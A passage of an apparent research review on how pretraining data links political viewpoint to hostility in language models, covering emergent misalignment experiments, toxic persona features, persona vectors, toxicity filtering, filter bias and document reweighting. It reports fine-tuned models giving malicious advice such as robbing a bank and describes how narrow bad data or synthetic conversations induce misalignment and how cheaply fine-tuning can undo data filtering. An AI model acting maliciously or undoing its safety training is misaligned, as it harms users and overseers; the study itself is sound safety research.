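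Pretraining also differs from these experiments because it mixes many kinds of documents. Graham and colleagues tested a mild version of this by adding 200 generic answers about programming and everyday tasks to the 200 economics answers. Econ-Left kept about half its shift (+0.10 on average, down from +0.20) and still shifted on all ten subjects. Econ-Right kept a significant shift on only two, the environment and science, and its extremity on the hard-right prompts fell from 0.40 to 0.22. The researchers suggest that right-leaning data has to overcome GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left, so dilution weakens its effect more. They did not rerun the hard-left prompts, so it is unclear whether mixing also makes Econ-Left less extreme. Since the effect shrinks this much when half the data is generic, it will probably be weaker still when the economics documents make up a tiny fraction of a corpus.

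The effect was also smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. The right-leaning answers shifted it by −0.04 on average, and the left-leaning ones by +0.09. The balanced answers shifted it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning ones did, so on this measure the rightward shift is hard to attribute to the politics of the data.

### Style, home region and taste

If a model infers a whole character from its training examples, the examples shouldn't need to mention politics to shift its political views. A small experiment tested this with writing style. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Donald Trump's posts. The same model then labelled almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on them nevertheless gave significantly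 more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a popular online quiz. Fine-tuning on an equal mix of rewritten and original excerpts had a smaller effect in the same direction.

In this experiment, register changed viewpoint, which is half of the chain that worries people about Grok, but the experiment didn't measure cruelty or deception. Trump's style is also easy to recognize as his, so the model may have responded to who was speaking rather than to bluntness or capital letters in general. Blunt text by unknown writers might not have the same effect.

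The results for regional identity were less clear. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one on 98 examples with teams from coastal American states and the other on 99 with teams from the South. He predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative, and asked both to rate nine political items from 0 to 9.

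The predicted split did not appear. Both versions moved away from the original in similar ways, with more support for the right to bear arms and for abortion. Both often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original answered 5. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the model to express opinions, or that the new ratings are partly noise from a less coherent model. When he asked one version to justify its rating on abortion, it replied "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection," which fits the second explanation.

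So a cue whose politics are obvious to people may not work on a model. The examples were also only a few words long, while the economics answers were each a full paragraph and contained much more information about their supposed author.

Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* suggests that the effect of an opinion's unpopularity could be mistaken for the effect of its politics. He fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. None of the answers were harmful or misleading, yet the model then gave bad or malicious answers to 15.9% of a standard set of unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, led to notably fewer such answers.

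If unpopularity is a cue for bad character, a viewpoint could become linked to antisocial traits just because few people in the corpus express it. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus they examined, so right-leaning views would be more at risk. Removing hostile right-leaning text would make the problem worse by making those views rarer. But this is a guess that extends an experiment on taste to politics, and it assumes that rare views work as a cue in the same way unpopular ones do.

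### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Woodruff's result belongs to a larger body of work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These experiments train a model on one kind of bad conduct and test for others. The training data contains no political viewpoint, so the experiments bear on the viewpoint-trait link only indirectly, but they do show how one trait can bring others with it.

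The best-known explanation comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) begins by showing that training a model on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects has the same effect as training it on insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car advice that, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

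To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each a direction in that activity. They trained it on activity from GPT-4o's pretraining text, on the theory that the relevant features form during pretraining. Then they compared models before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features, of about 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Finally, they steered the original model by adding each feature's direction to its activity as it wrote, and checked which features made it misbehave.

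Ten features stood out. Wang and colleagues call the strongest one the toxic persona, and it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's published examples include two German servicemen laughing about shooting up a crowded market square, a scheming girl in Harry Potter fan fiction and a man boasting about a system for seducing women. Steering towards this feature made the ordinary model malicious, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice.

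Their explanation, much like the one Marks and colleagues later gave, is that training on bad advice strengthens a nasty character the model learned in pretraining, including the character's other traits. If the corpus had also taught the model that such a character holds certain political views, the training would strengthen those too. None of the ten feature descriptions mentions a political position, although nobody on the team was looking for one.

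The finding helps developers working on the corpus because it ties bad conduct to kinds of text they can find. But that text includes war history, satire and novels, which a model needs to understand people. The misalignment may also be easy to correct later, since another 120 examples of secure code lowered one misaligned model's score from 15% to nearly zero.

### Trait directions form early

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such directions appear. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that tracks a trait. To compute one, they had the model continue stories about characters with the trait and stories about characters with its opposite, then subtracted the average activity for the second set from the average for the first. They did this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous)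 at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have published intermediate versions.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They could have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. The vector for evil formed quickly, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions (1 would mean the same direction), but adding them to the finished assistant's activity still raised the matching trait. Vectors also appeared early in Apertus-8B, a second open model, but its early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

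Post-training left the directions in place but changed how strongly the model expressed them. Most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy came at the stage where OLMo 3 learned from preferences between pairs of answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining, especially its early part, is the natural place to intervene.

If a direction for evil appears after a fraction of a percent of ordinary text, it is probably hard to stop a model from learning one. A developer might not want to, because a model that can't represent cruelty can't recognise it. A corpus method could instead change what the direction becomes associated with. None of the four traits in the study was political, so it doesn't show whether or when a political viewpoint becomes associated with them. To find out, someone could extract a vector for conservative or progressive opinion at the same 17 points and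 measure its angle to the vector for evil.

The study does hint at a link between evil and register, since the vectors for "evil" and "impolite" changed in parallel during pretraining. The researchers think the two may be intertwined, which would fit a corpus in which cruel people are usually also rude.

Work on a different model suggests that conduct and tone are mostly separate. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's activity therefore came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subject areas, including computer code, the differences fell largely within the same small set of directions, called a subspace. Only about 18%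 of this subspace overlapped with a similar one for style.

Nadaf found this subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether the fine-tuning depends on it. Blocking it throughout training on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which would be a serious drawback in a defence. Three attempts to remove the disposition by editing the weights after training failed.

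On this evidence, bad examples activate something the model already has. But Nadaf extracted the subspace after the model had been through post-training, so it could have come from either pretraining or post-training. If the same split between conduct and style holds for politics, rewriting hostile documents in a calmer tone would leave most of the problem in place. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because the experiment compared reckless speakers with careful ones in a single model.

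### Which documents activate these features

If pretraining creates the nasty characters, it should be possible to find the text they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified 23 features that cause misalignment when turned up, ran one million web pages from an open pretraining corpus through the models, and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each feature.

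The top-ranked pages were full of villains, domination and coercive control, and many were descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. Blogs and opinion posts on political or morally loaded topics were also common, and some features responded to mockery and cynicism on almost any subject. This is a rare empirical sign that political writing and nasty personas share features inside a model. The researchers did not record which side the posts took, so we can't tell whether one viewpoint is more affected. First-person accounts of abuse also ranked highly, so a filter based on these features would risk removing victims' writing along with the descriptions of villains.

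One of the strongest features was labeled "prescriptive gender morality", and turning it up in Gemma 2 produced misaligned answers 35% of the time. The feature made the model prescribe how men and women should behave, and a judge that marks such answers as misaligned may be scoring the viewpoint. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of a direct connection between a political position and bad conduct than it appears.

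The team then fine-tuned models on the pages they had found. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 of the most relevant pages, had a language model write a question for each page to answer, and cleaned up the formatting while keeping the human author's content and tone. The fine-tuning did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on deliberately bad medical, legal or security advice had produced rates between 17% and 35%.

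They then had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer pairs that used each page only as a starting point. Training on these pairs raised misalignment to as much as 10.8% while the models stayed mostly coherent, and pairs made from one model's pages also raised misalignment in another. The subject matter contributed, since the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with pairs based on the selected pages as with pairs based on random ones. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

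Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs may attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than teach a new one. If so, ordinary web text would do this poorly because it doesn't look like an assistant talking. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from that of a language model's phrasing, so either could be responsible.

The experiment added 1,000 hostile web pages to models that had already read an enormous amount of similar text, so it doesn't show that such pages are harmless or that cleaning the corpus is pointless. Testing that would require leaving the text out of pretraining from the start, which the researchers say they could not afford to do. They also used a stand-in for the models' real training data, which is not public. Developers should look especially hard at any synthetic conversations in a corpus, because a small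 number of them can have effects that a similar number of web pages can't.

The same finding limits what one can infer from Econ-Right, because its 200 training answers were also synthetic and in question-and-answer form. Nobody has shown that 200 essays by human conservative economists would have the same effect, and they might not, given this finding.

### Political tests and model judges

Many studies of viewpoint in language models, including the Trump-style experiment, rely on the political compass test. Test-takers rate their agreement with 62 statements and receive an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 2,700 runs of the test on four open models, with varied prompt wording and with fine-tuning on eight datasets, four with political content and four neutral.

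Rewording the prompt and fine-tuning the model both changed the scores, but it made no clear difference whether the fine-tuning data was political or neutral. Each model was fine-tuned on four kinds of task, giving 16 comparisons for each type of data. Neutral data significantly shifted the social score in 15 of them, and political data did so in 13. Each type significantly shifted the economic score in 11. Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and they doubt that the test measures a stable property of a model. Their results for another quiz, 8 Values, were similar.

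A shift on such a test therefore means little without a comparison model trained the same way on neutral data. The Trump-style experiment included a model trained on the original Wallace excerpts, which helps, but it ran only one test, ten times. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* proposes to measure a different dimension, using an established questionnaire on authoritarian tendencies and the model's ratings of world leaders. That could be more informative than a left-right score, though it would still measure opinions and not how a model treats its users.

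Graham and colleagues did better by checking their judge's scores against two methods that need no judge. On 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, they calculated how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The gap was 0.047 for the original model, 0.008 for Econ-Right and 0.072 for Econ-Left. These shifts are in the same direction as the judge's scores. But the gap hardly changed on survey questions about race, the subject of many of Econ-Right's most extreme open-ended answers. Multiple-choice questions can evidently miss what a model will write in open-ended answers.

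The other check made models choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. In Gemma-3, the right-leaning economics answers cut the share of left-leaning choices by 18 percentage points, and the left-leaning answers raised it by 7. The judge had instead found a larger shift to the left, so the direction in which the model seems easier to push depends on the measure.

Using language models as judges is a particular problem for research on the viewpoint-trait link. GPT-4.1 judged fine-tuned versions of itself, and OpenAI models also graded the misalignment experiments at OpenAI and those of Vetter and colleagues. *PoliticsBench* found that most models lean left, and a judge that leans left may rate an ordinary conservative answer as more extreme than its progressive counterpart. The scores would then show a link between conservatism and bad character that came only from the judge's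 bias. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their judge could be biased in this way. They read every answer to the open questions that the judge had flagged and largely agreed with it, but this can't catch extreme answers from the other side that the judge didn't flag. A stronger check would give the judge pairs of answers that are equally rude or dishonest and differ only in the political side they take, and see whether it scores them the same.

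## Filtering hostile text out of the corpus

The most obvious way to weaken the link between political viewpoint and antisocial traits is to remove hostile text before training, and many developers already filter their corpora for general safety. The result depends on a classifier, which can have the same biases as the models used to grade answers. Even a filter that treats both political sides alike leaves part of the link in place.

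### How a filter works

The developer scores every document with a classifier, usually a small model, and removes those that score above a set threshold. The corpus is then smaller, so the developer either adds other text or trains for longer on what remains.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, show that the amount of text a toxicity filter removes depends heavily on its threshold. They used the Perspective API, a tool trained on people's ratings of online forum comments. It scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to an identity group. On C4, a public corpus of web pages, a threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the text and a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%. A low threshold catches more hostile text but also removes more civil text that resembles it.

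Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents is slow, so developers may first apply a faster check. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents, and a classifier could then check the rest. For pretraining, the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the list had flagged. In one version of midtraining, they used both stages and replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on about as much science as before. The political equivalent would be to replace a hostile essay on immigration with a civil one.

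### What an even-handed filter does to the link

Suppose a filter applied to the invented corpus of 1,000 documents removes 90% of the hostile documents from each viewpoint and no civil ones.

| | Hostile | Civil | Total | Share hostile | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% | 50% |
| B before | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% | 50% |
| A after | 10 | 400 | 410 | 2.4% | 56% |
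| B after | 20 | 300 | 320 | 6.3% | 44% |

The filter divided the odds of hostility by ten at both A and B, so their ratio stayed the same. The odds are now 10 to 400 at A and 20 to 300 at B, and dividing the first by the second still gives 0.375. The gap in hostility shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 4, so a developer who checked only the gap would wrongly think the link had almost disappeared.

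B also fell from 50% of the corpus to 44%, because more of its documents were hostile. A filter that ignores politics can therefore change the political balance. It also removes some documents that express a viewpoint as much as hostility. For example, if 50 of the hostile B documents are calls for violence, the filter removes about 45 of them.

Wrongly removing civil documents doesn't change the odds ratio either, as long as the filter does it equally often on both sides. In general,

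odds ratio after = odds ratio before × (h_A ÷ c_A) ÷ (h_B ÷ c_B)

where h is the share of hostile documents that the filter leaves in at each viewpoint, and c is the share of civil documents that it leaves in. If both shares are the same for A and B, the added terms cancel. Only a filter that errs differently by viewpoint can change the ratio.

The ratio matters because not all prompts are neutral. Suppose again that a model's characters match the corpus, and that someone prompts it with a thread of insults that a hostile character is 20 times as likely as a civil one to continue. Before filtering, the chance of a hostile reply is 83% from an A character and 93% from a B character. After filtering, it is 33% from A and 57% from B. Filtering makes hostile replies much less likely from both, but it widens the gap between the viewpoints from 10 points to 24. Two-thirds of the hostile documents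 also express B both before and after filtering, so anything that made the model hostile would still tend to move it towards B.

The developer could replace every removed document with a civil one of the same viewpoint, which would bring A and B back to 500 each and raise the ratio to 0.49. This improvement would come from the added text, and it would require 180 more civil B documents than the corpus had. The developer could instead make the filter stricter on B. Catching just over 96% of hostile B documents and 90% of hostile A ones would bring the ratio to 1, but it would also cut B's share of the corpus to 43%. Both options require the developer to label documents by viewpoint, which ordinary toxicity filters don't do.

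### Filter errors by dialect and group

In practice, filters treat some groups' writing differently. The best-known example is the original C4 filter, which removed any page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, reports that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. O'Brien and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues as evidence of cultural bias in content moderation.

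Newer filters rely more on trained models than on word lists, but the problem persists. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in the English associated with white Americans.

These audits may overstate how often filters remove writing by real speakers of the dialect. Both identified dialect with the same classifier, which its developers had fitted to tweets. When Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check some of the C4 documents it had picked out, the speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of those where the classifier was least confident and only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names, and a filter ought to remove lists of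 search terms.

Filters can also change who appears in a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages that mentioned people they could identify. All five filters aimed at harmful language removed mentions of Western women more often than mentions of Western men. One word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of women and 2.3% of the mentions of men. Some of this gap reflects the subject of the pages, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

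Developers can't avoid these errors by choosing a popular classifier, because classifiers differ in what they flag as harmful. In the same study, one classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that the systems' results were more consistent for statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about education, interests and class. Results also varied widely for statements about Christians. The choice of system could therefore affect whether criticism of a particular group stays in the corpus, and some of these groups matter more to one political side than the other.

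### Filter errors by politics

There seems to be no published audit of how often pretraining filters wrongly remove left-leaning and right-leaning documents. The odds-ratio formula requires these rates, and for now the evidence about them is indirect.

The people who label a toxicity filter's training examples could introduce political error. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) asked Republicans, Democrats and independents to label comments on LGBTQ+ news. The groups disagreed along political lines, even though they had the same comments and guidelines. Models fine-tuned separately on each group's labels agreed with one another more than the people had, but some of the political difference remained.

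Prompting can also shift a model's judgments. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) describes a test in which six language models moderated thousands of hateful texts and memes while playing characters with different politics. The models' decisions shifted toward their characters' ideologies, but overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this kind of bias in a pretraining filter. However, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) reports no correlation between a character's position on the political compass and the model's decisions about hateful memes. Filters don't normally play political characters, so neither result measures how large their errors are.

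Writing style may be a more important source of error. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that a classifier meant to find educational text gives a document a higher score when it is rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. If toxicity classifiers also respond to style, they will remove kind but profane posts and keep polite race science, along with text like the dry economics answers that made GPT-4.1 more extreme.

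If one side writes more bluntly, a filter that mistakes bluntness for hostility will remove more of that side's civil text. Suppose B's civil authors are blunter, and the filter wrongly removes 20% of their documents but only 5% of A's civil ones, while still catching 90% of hostile text on both sides. The corpus then has 10 hostile and 380 civil documents from A, and 20 hostile and 240 civil ones from B. The odds ratio falls from 0.375 to about 0.32, so the link between viewpoint and hostility is stronger than before filtering, and B's share of the corpus drops to 40%. The filter has removed blunt but civil B documents that could have taught the model that B doesn't imply cruelty.

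Outsiders can rarely check for such errors. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies say they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but that none of them gives precise details of what it removed or how it measured success.

### Effects on behaviour and ability

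Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small today, and changed one property of the data at a time. This let them measure how the toxicity filter affected the finished model. The table shows the change in average score on a range of question-answering tasks, compared with a model trained on all of C4.

| Perspective threshold | Text kept | Change in average score |
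|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Heavier filtering of toxic text made models generate less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus instead produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity, and raised the average question-answering score by 1.7%.

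Longpre and colleagues point out that the lower scores may simply come from training on less text. But they also tested a quality filter, which keeps text resembling books and reputable websites. Even when it removed more than half the corpus, the average score was 0.7% above the unfiltered model's. So it matters which text a developer removes, as well as how much. In another corpus they examined, books contained the most profane and sexual language but were also among the text the quality classifier rated highest. A strict toxicity filter is therefore likely to remove some good writing.

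Quality filtering made models produce more toxic text, so it isn't a substitute for toxicity filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a quality filter based on Wikipedia kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

The researchers used the Perspective API both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' output. The reduction in toxic output could therefore mean that a model learned to avoid the wording this tool flags while expressing the same contempt in other words. The researchers also didn't label political viewpoint, so they didn't measure its link to toxicity.

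A smaller experiment separates the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of having less text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in this corpus as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model without those sentences and another without an equal number of ordinary ones.

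Both models did slightly worse on tests of grammar and general knowledge, but only the one trained without toxic sentences became much less biased. Bias here means preferring a stereotypical sentence, for example about gender or race, to one that contradicts the stereotype. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias only a little. Trhlik and colleagues attribute the drop in bias to removing the toxicity rather than to the smaller corpus. They repeated a different experiment in the study with several random starting points but don't report doing so for this one, so chance may have played a part.

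The BabyLM result concerns what the model associates with a group of people, so it is closer to the viewpoint-trait link than a count of toxic replies. But the toxic sentence itself often states the stereotype, so deleting the sentence deletes the association. The link between viewpoint and hostility depends on how often the two occur together across the whole corpus, and an even-handed filter leaves their odds ratio unchanged. The BabyLM result therefore gives some reason to expect less prejudice from a filtered model, but little reason to expect its remaining hostility to be independent of its politics.

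### Removing knowledge and removing a disposition

The strongest results for filtering concern technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the flagged biology documents. On questions without multiple-choice options to compare, the filtered models scored at the level of chance on weapons-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filter cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance and preserved useful abilities.

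Filtering for toxicity has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Li and colleagues suggested that bad data may lead to good models. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from Maini and colleagues further and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and that a prompt containing examples of bad answers could still make them misbehave.

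O'Brien et al. suspect that the difference comes from what the model has to learn. Explaining how a virus spreads requires precise facts that appear in a small part of the corpus, and a model can't easily infer them from the rest if a developer removes those documents. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require such precise knowledge, since a model can learn how people express contempt and hurt one another from novels, court reports and history. Maini et al. and Li et al. add that a model may need to learn about harmful behaviour in order to resist it, which would fit the finding of Longpre et al. that filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity.

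This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the studies differed in model size as well as in what they filtered. If it is right, hostility in expressing one viewpoint will be particularly hard to remove. Even if a corpus had no hostile B documents, the model could learn B's positions from civil essays and hostility from villains in fiction, then combine them when prompted for both. Filtering might still make that combination less likely by default.

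Filtering also can't control what a model reads after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Similarly, a better-filtered corpus might have made Grok less likely to join hateful threads on X, but it would still have read them.

### How long filtering lasts

A filter is of limited use if a little later training can undo it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge they had filtered out by fine-tuning their models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, in runs of up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly undid the post-training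 protection in the others.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study led partly from the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing, despite the filter's more than tenfold advantage in durability.

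Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of human text. They pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that left out viral proteins. Compared with unfiltered models, the filtered ones were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others, and the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought even the largest filtered model's predictions of viral sequences up to those of an unfiltered model, for $47 to $79 of computing. This recovery cost more for larger models, so the price could rise further at larger scales, although the study can't show by how much.

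The remaining obstacle is finding the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology dataset they used for fine-tuning belongs to a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Hostile political text is easier to get, because anyone can collect it from social media in an afternoon. A developer could also restore hostility unintentionally. Fine-tuning on users' posts to make a chatbot sound more natural could supply the same kind of text that the filter removed, along with any association between hostility and viewpoint in those posts.

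## Reweighting documents by viewpoint and trait

A filter that treats both political sides alike leaves the odds ratio between viewpoint and hostility unchanged. Reweighting can bring the ratio to exactly 1 without deleting anything, because a document's weight can depend on both its viewpoint and its hostility. In theory, this works for any corpus with accurate labels. Real labels contain errors and omit a lot, and most of the evidence from trained models concerns attributes other than politics.

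### Weights that make viewpoint and hostility independent

Let P(*v*) be the share of documents that express viewpoint *v*, P(*c*) the share with conduct *c* (hostile or civil), and P(*v*, *c*) the share with both. If viewpoint and conduct were independent, P(*v*, *c*) would equal P(*v*) × P(*c*). So the developer gives each document the weight

w(*v*, *c*) = P(*v*) × P(*c*) ÷ P(*v*, *c*)

which is the share its combination would have under independence, divided by the share it actually has. In the invented corpus of 1,000 documents, hostile A documents would make up 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, of an independent corpus. They make up 10% of the real one, so each gets a weight of 1.5.

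| | Documents | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| A civil | 400 | 0.875 | 350 |
| B hostile | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| B civil | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |

Hostility is now 30% at both viewpoints. The balance between A and B and the overall amount of hostility haven't changed. If a model's characters matched the weighted corpus, training it on B's answers would leave the hostile share at 30% instead of raising it to 40%, and rewarding civility would no longer favour A.

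Unequal weights waste some data, because the model learns less from documents with low weights. This loss is usually measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is the number of equally weighted documents that would give an equally precise average. Here it is 1,000² ÷ 1,052, or about 950, so the developer loses the equivalent of about 50 documents. If a developer reweighted only the partisan documents in a full corpus, about 5.4% of the total by Ceron and colleagues' count, the effective sample size of the whole corpus would fall by only about 0.3%.

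The method equalises the viewpoints partly by giving A's hostile documents more weight, which has the drawback of raising A's hostile share from 20% to 30%. The formula keeps overall hostility at 30% because that was the corpus's rate, but any weights that give A and B the same hostile share will remove the association. For example, the developer could leave A's weights unchanged and give hostile B documents a weight of 0.5 and civil ones 1.33. Both viewpoints would then be 20% hostile, and the effective sample size would be about 923.

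A developer can also filter first to lower the level of hostility, then reweight the remaining documents to remove the difference between viewpoints. If the filter removes 90% of hostile documents from both sides and the developer applies independence weights to the rest, hostility falls to about 4% at each viewpoint. The thread of insults from the filtering example would then draw a hostile reply 46% of the time for either viewpoint, compared with 90% under reweighting alone.

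### Rare combinations

The weights become extreme when one combination is scarce. Suppose viewpoint A has 10 hostile documents and 490 civil ones, while B has 290 hostile and 210 civil. Overall hostility is still 30%, but each hostile A document now needs a weight of 15. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 316, and ten documents carry 15% of the total weight. If only two or three people wrote those ten documents, the model will learn a lot about those particular authors.

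A developer who samples documents instead of weighting their loss would have to show the model each of the ten documents about 15 times, which is probably too many. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a fixed set of specialised text between one and seven times and filled the rest of the training budget with fresh web pages. Results on unseen mathematics text were best at about five repetitions, while results for Wikipedia, code and medical text peaked earlier. The peak came after fewer repetitions when the text was harder to predict. They didn't test hostile forum posts, but there is no obvious reason to expect that such posts could be repeated more times than mathematics before results worsen.

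Capping the weight at 5 raises the effective sample to about 698, but the odds ratio reaches only 0.33. Although that is a large improvement on the original 0.015, the association is still stronger than in the first corpus. Matching B to A's low rate of hostility appears to work better, with an effective sample of about 608. But it gives each hostile B document a weight of about 0.03, which is almost the same as filtering those documents out.

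A second possible problem with scarcity is that a model can fail to learn rare material at all. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of them when they made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. A smaller model trained on each biography about 3,000 times, at a 20% share, still scored near zero. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which a model uses where it reduces the loss most, and the share needed for learning falls as models grow.

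This matters for a viewpoint with few civil writers, since a small model might never learn what those writers are like. However, memorising thousands of birthplaces takes much more capacity than learning that people who hold a view can be civil. The thresholds for learning a political association are probably far lower, though nobody has measured them.

### Why balancing left and right doesn't break the link

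A simpler proposal is to give the model equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. This changes the politics of the corpus but does nothing to the link. If the weight depends only on viewpoint, call it g(*v*), then the weighted share of hostile documents at viewpoint *v* is

g(*v*)P(*v*, hostile) ÷ [g(*v*)P(*v*, hostile) + g(*v*)P(*v*, civil)]

and g(*v*) cancels. The hostile share at each viewpoint stays exactly what it was.

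Suppose A supplies 500 documents and B 250, roughly the imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found between left and right in pretraining corpora. As before, 20% of A's documents and 40% of B's are hostile. Doubling B's weight makes the two sides equal in volume, but B is still 40% hostile, and the hostile share of the whole corpus rises from 27% to 30%. A developer therefore can't expect balancing the volume to separate viewpoint from hostility, though it might help in another way if models treat rare opinions as a sign of bad character, as Woodruff's results on unpopular tastes hint.

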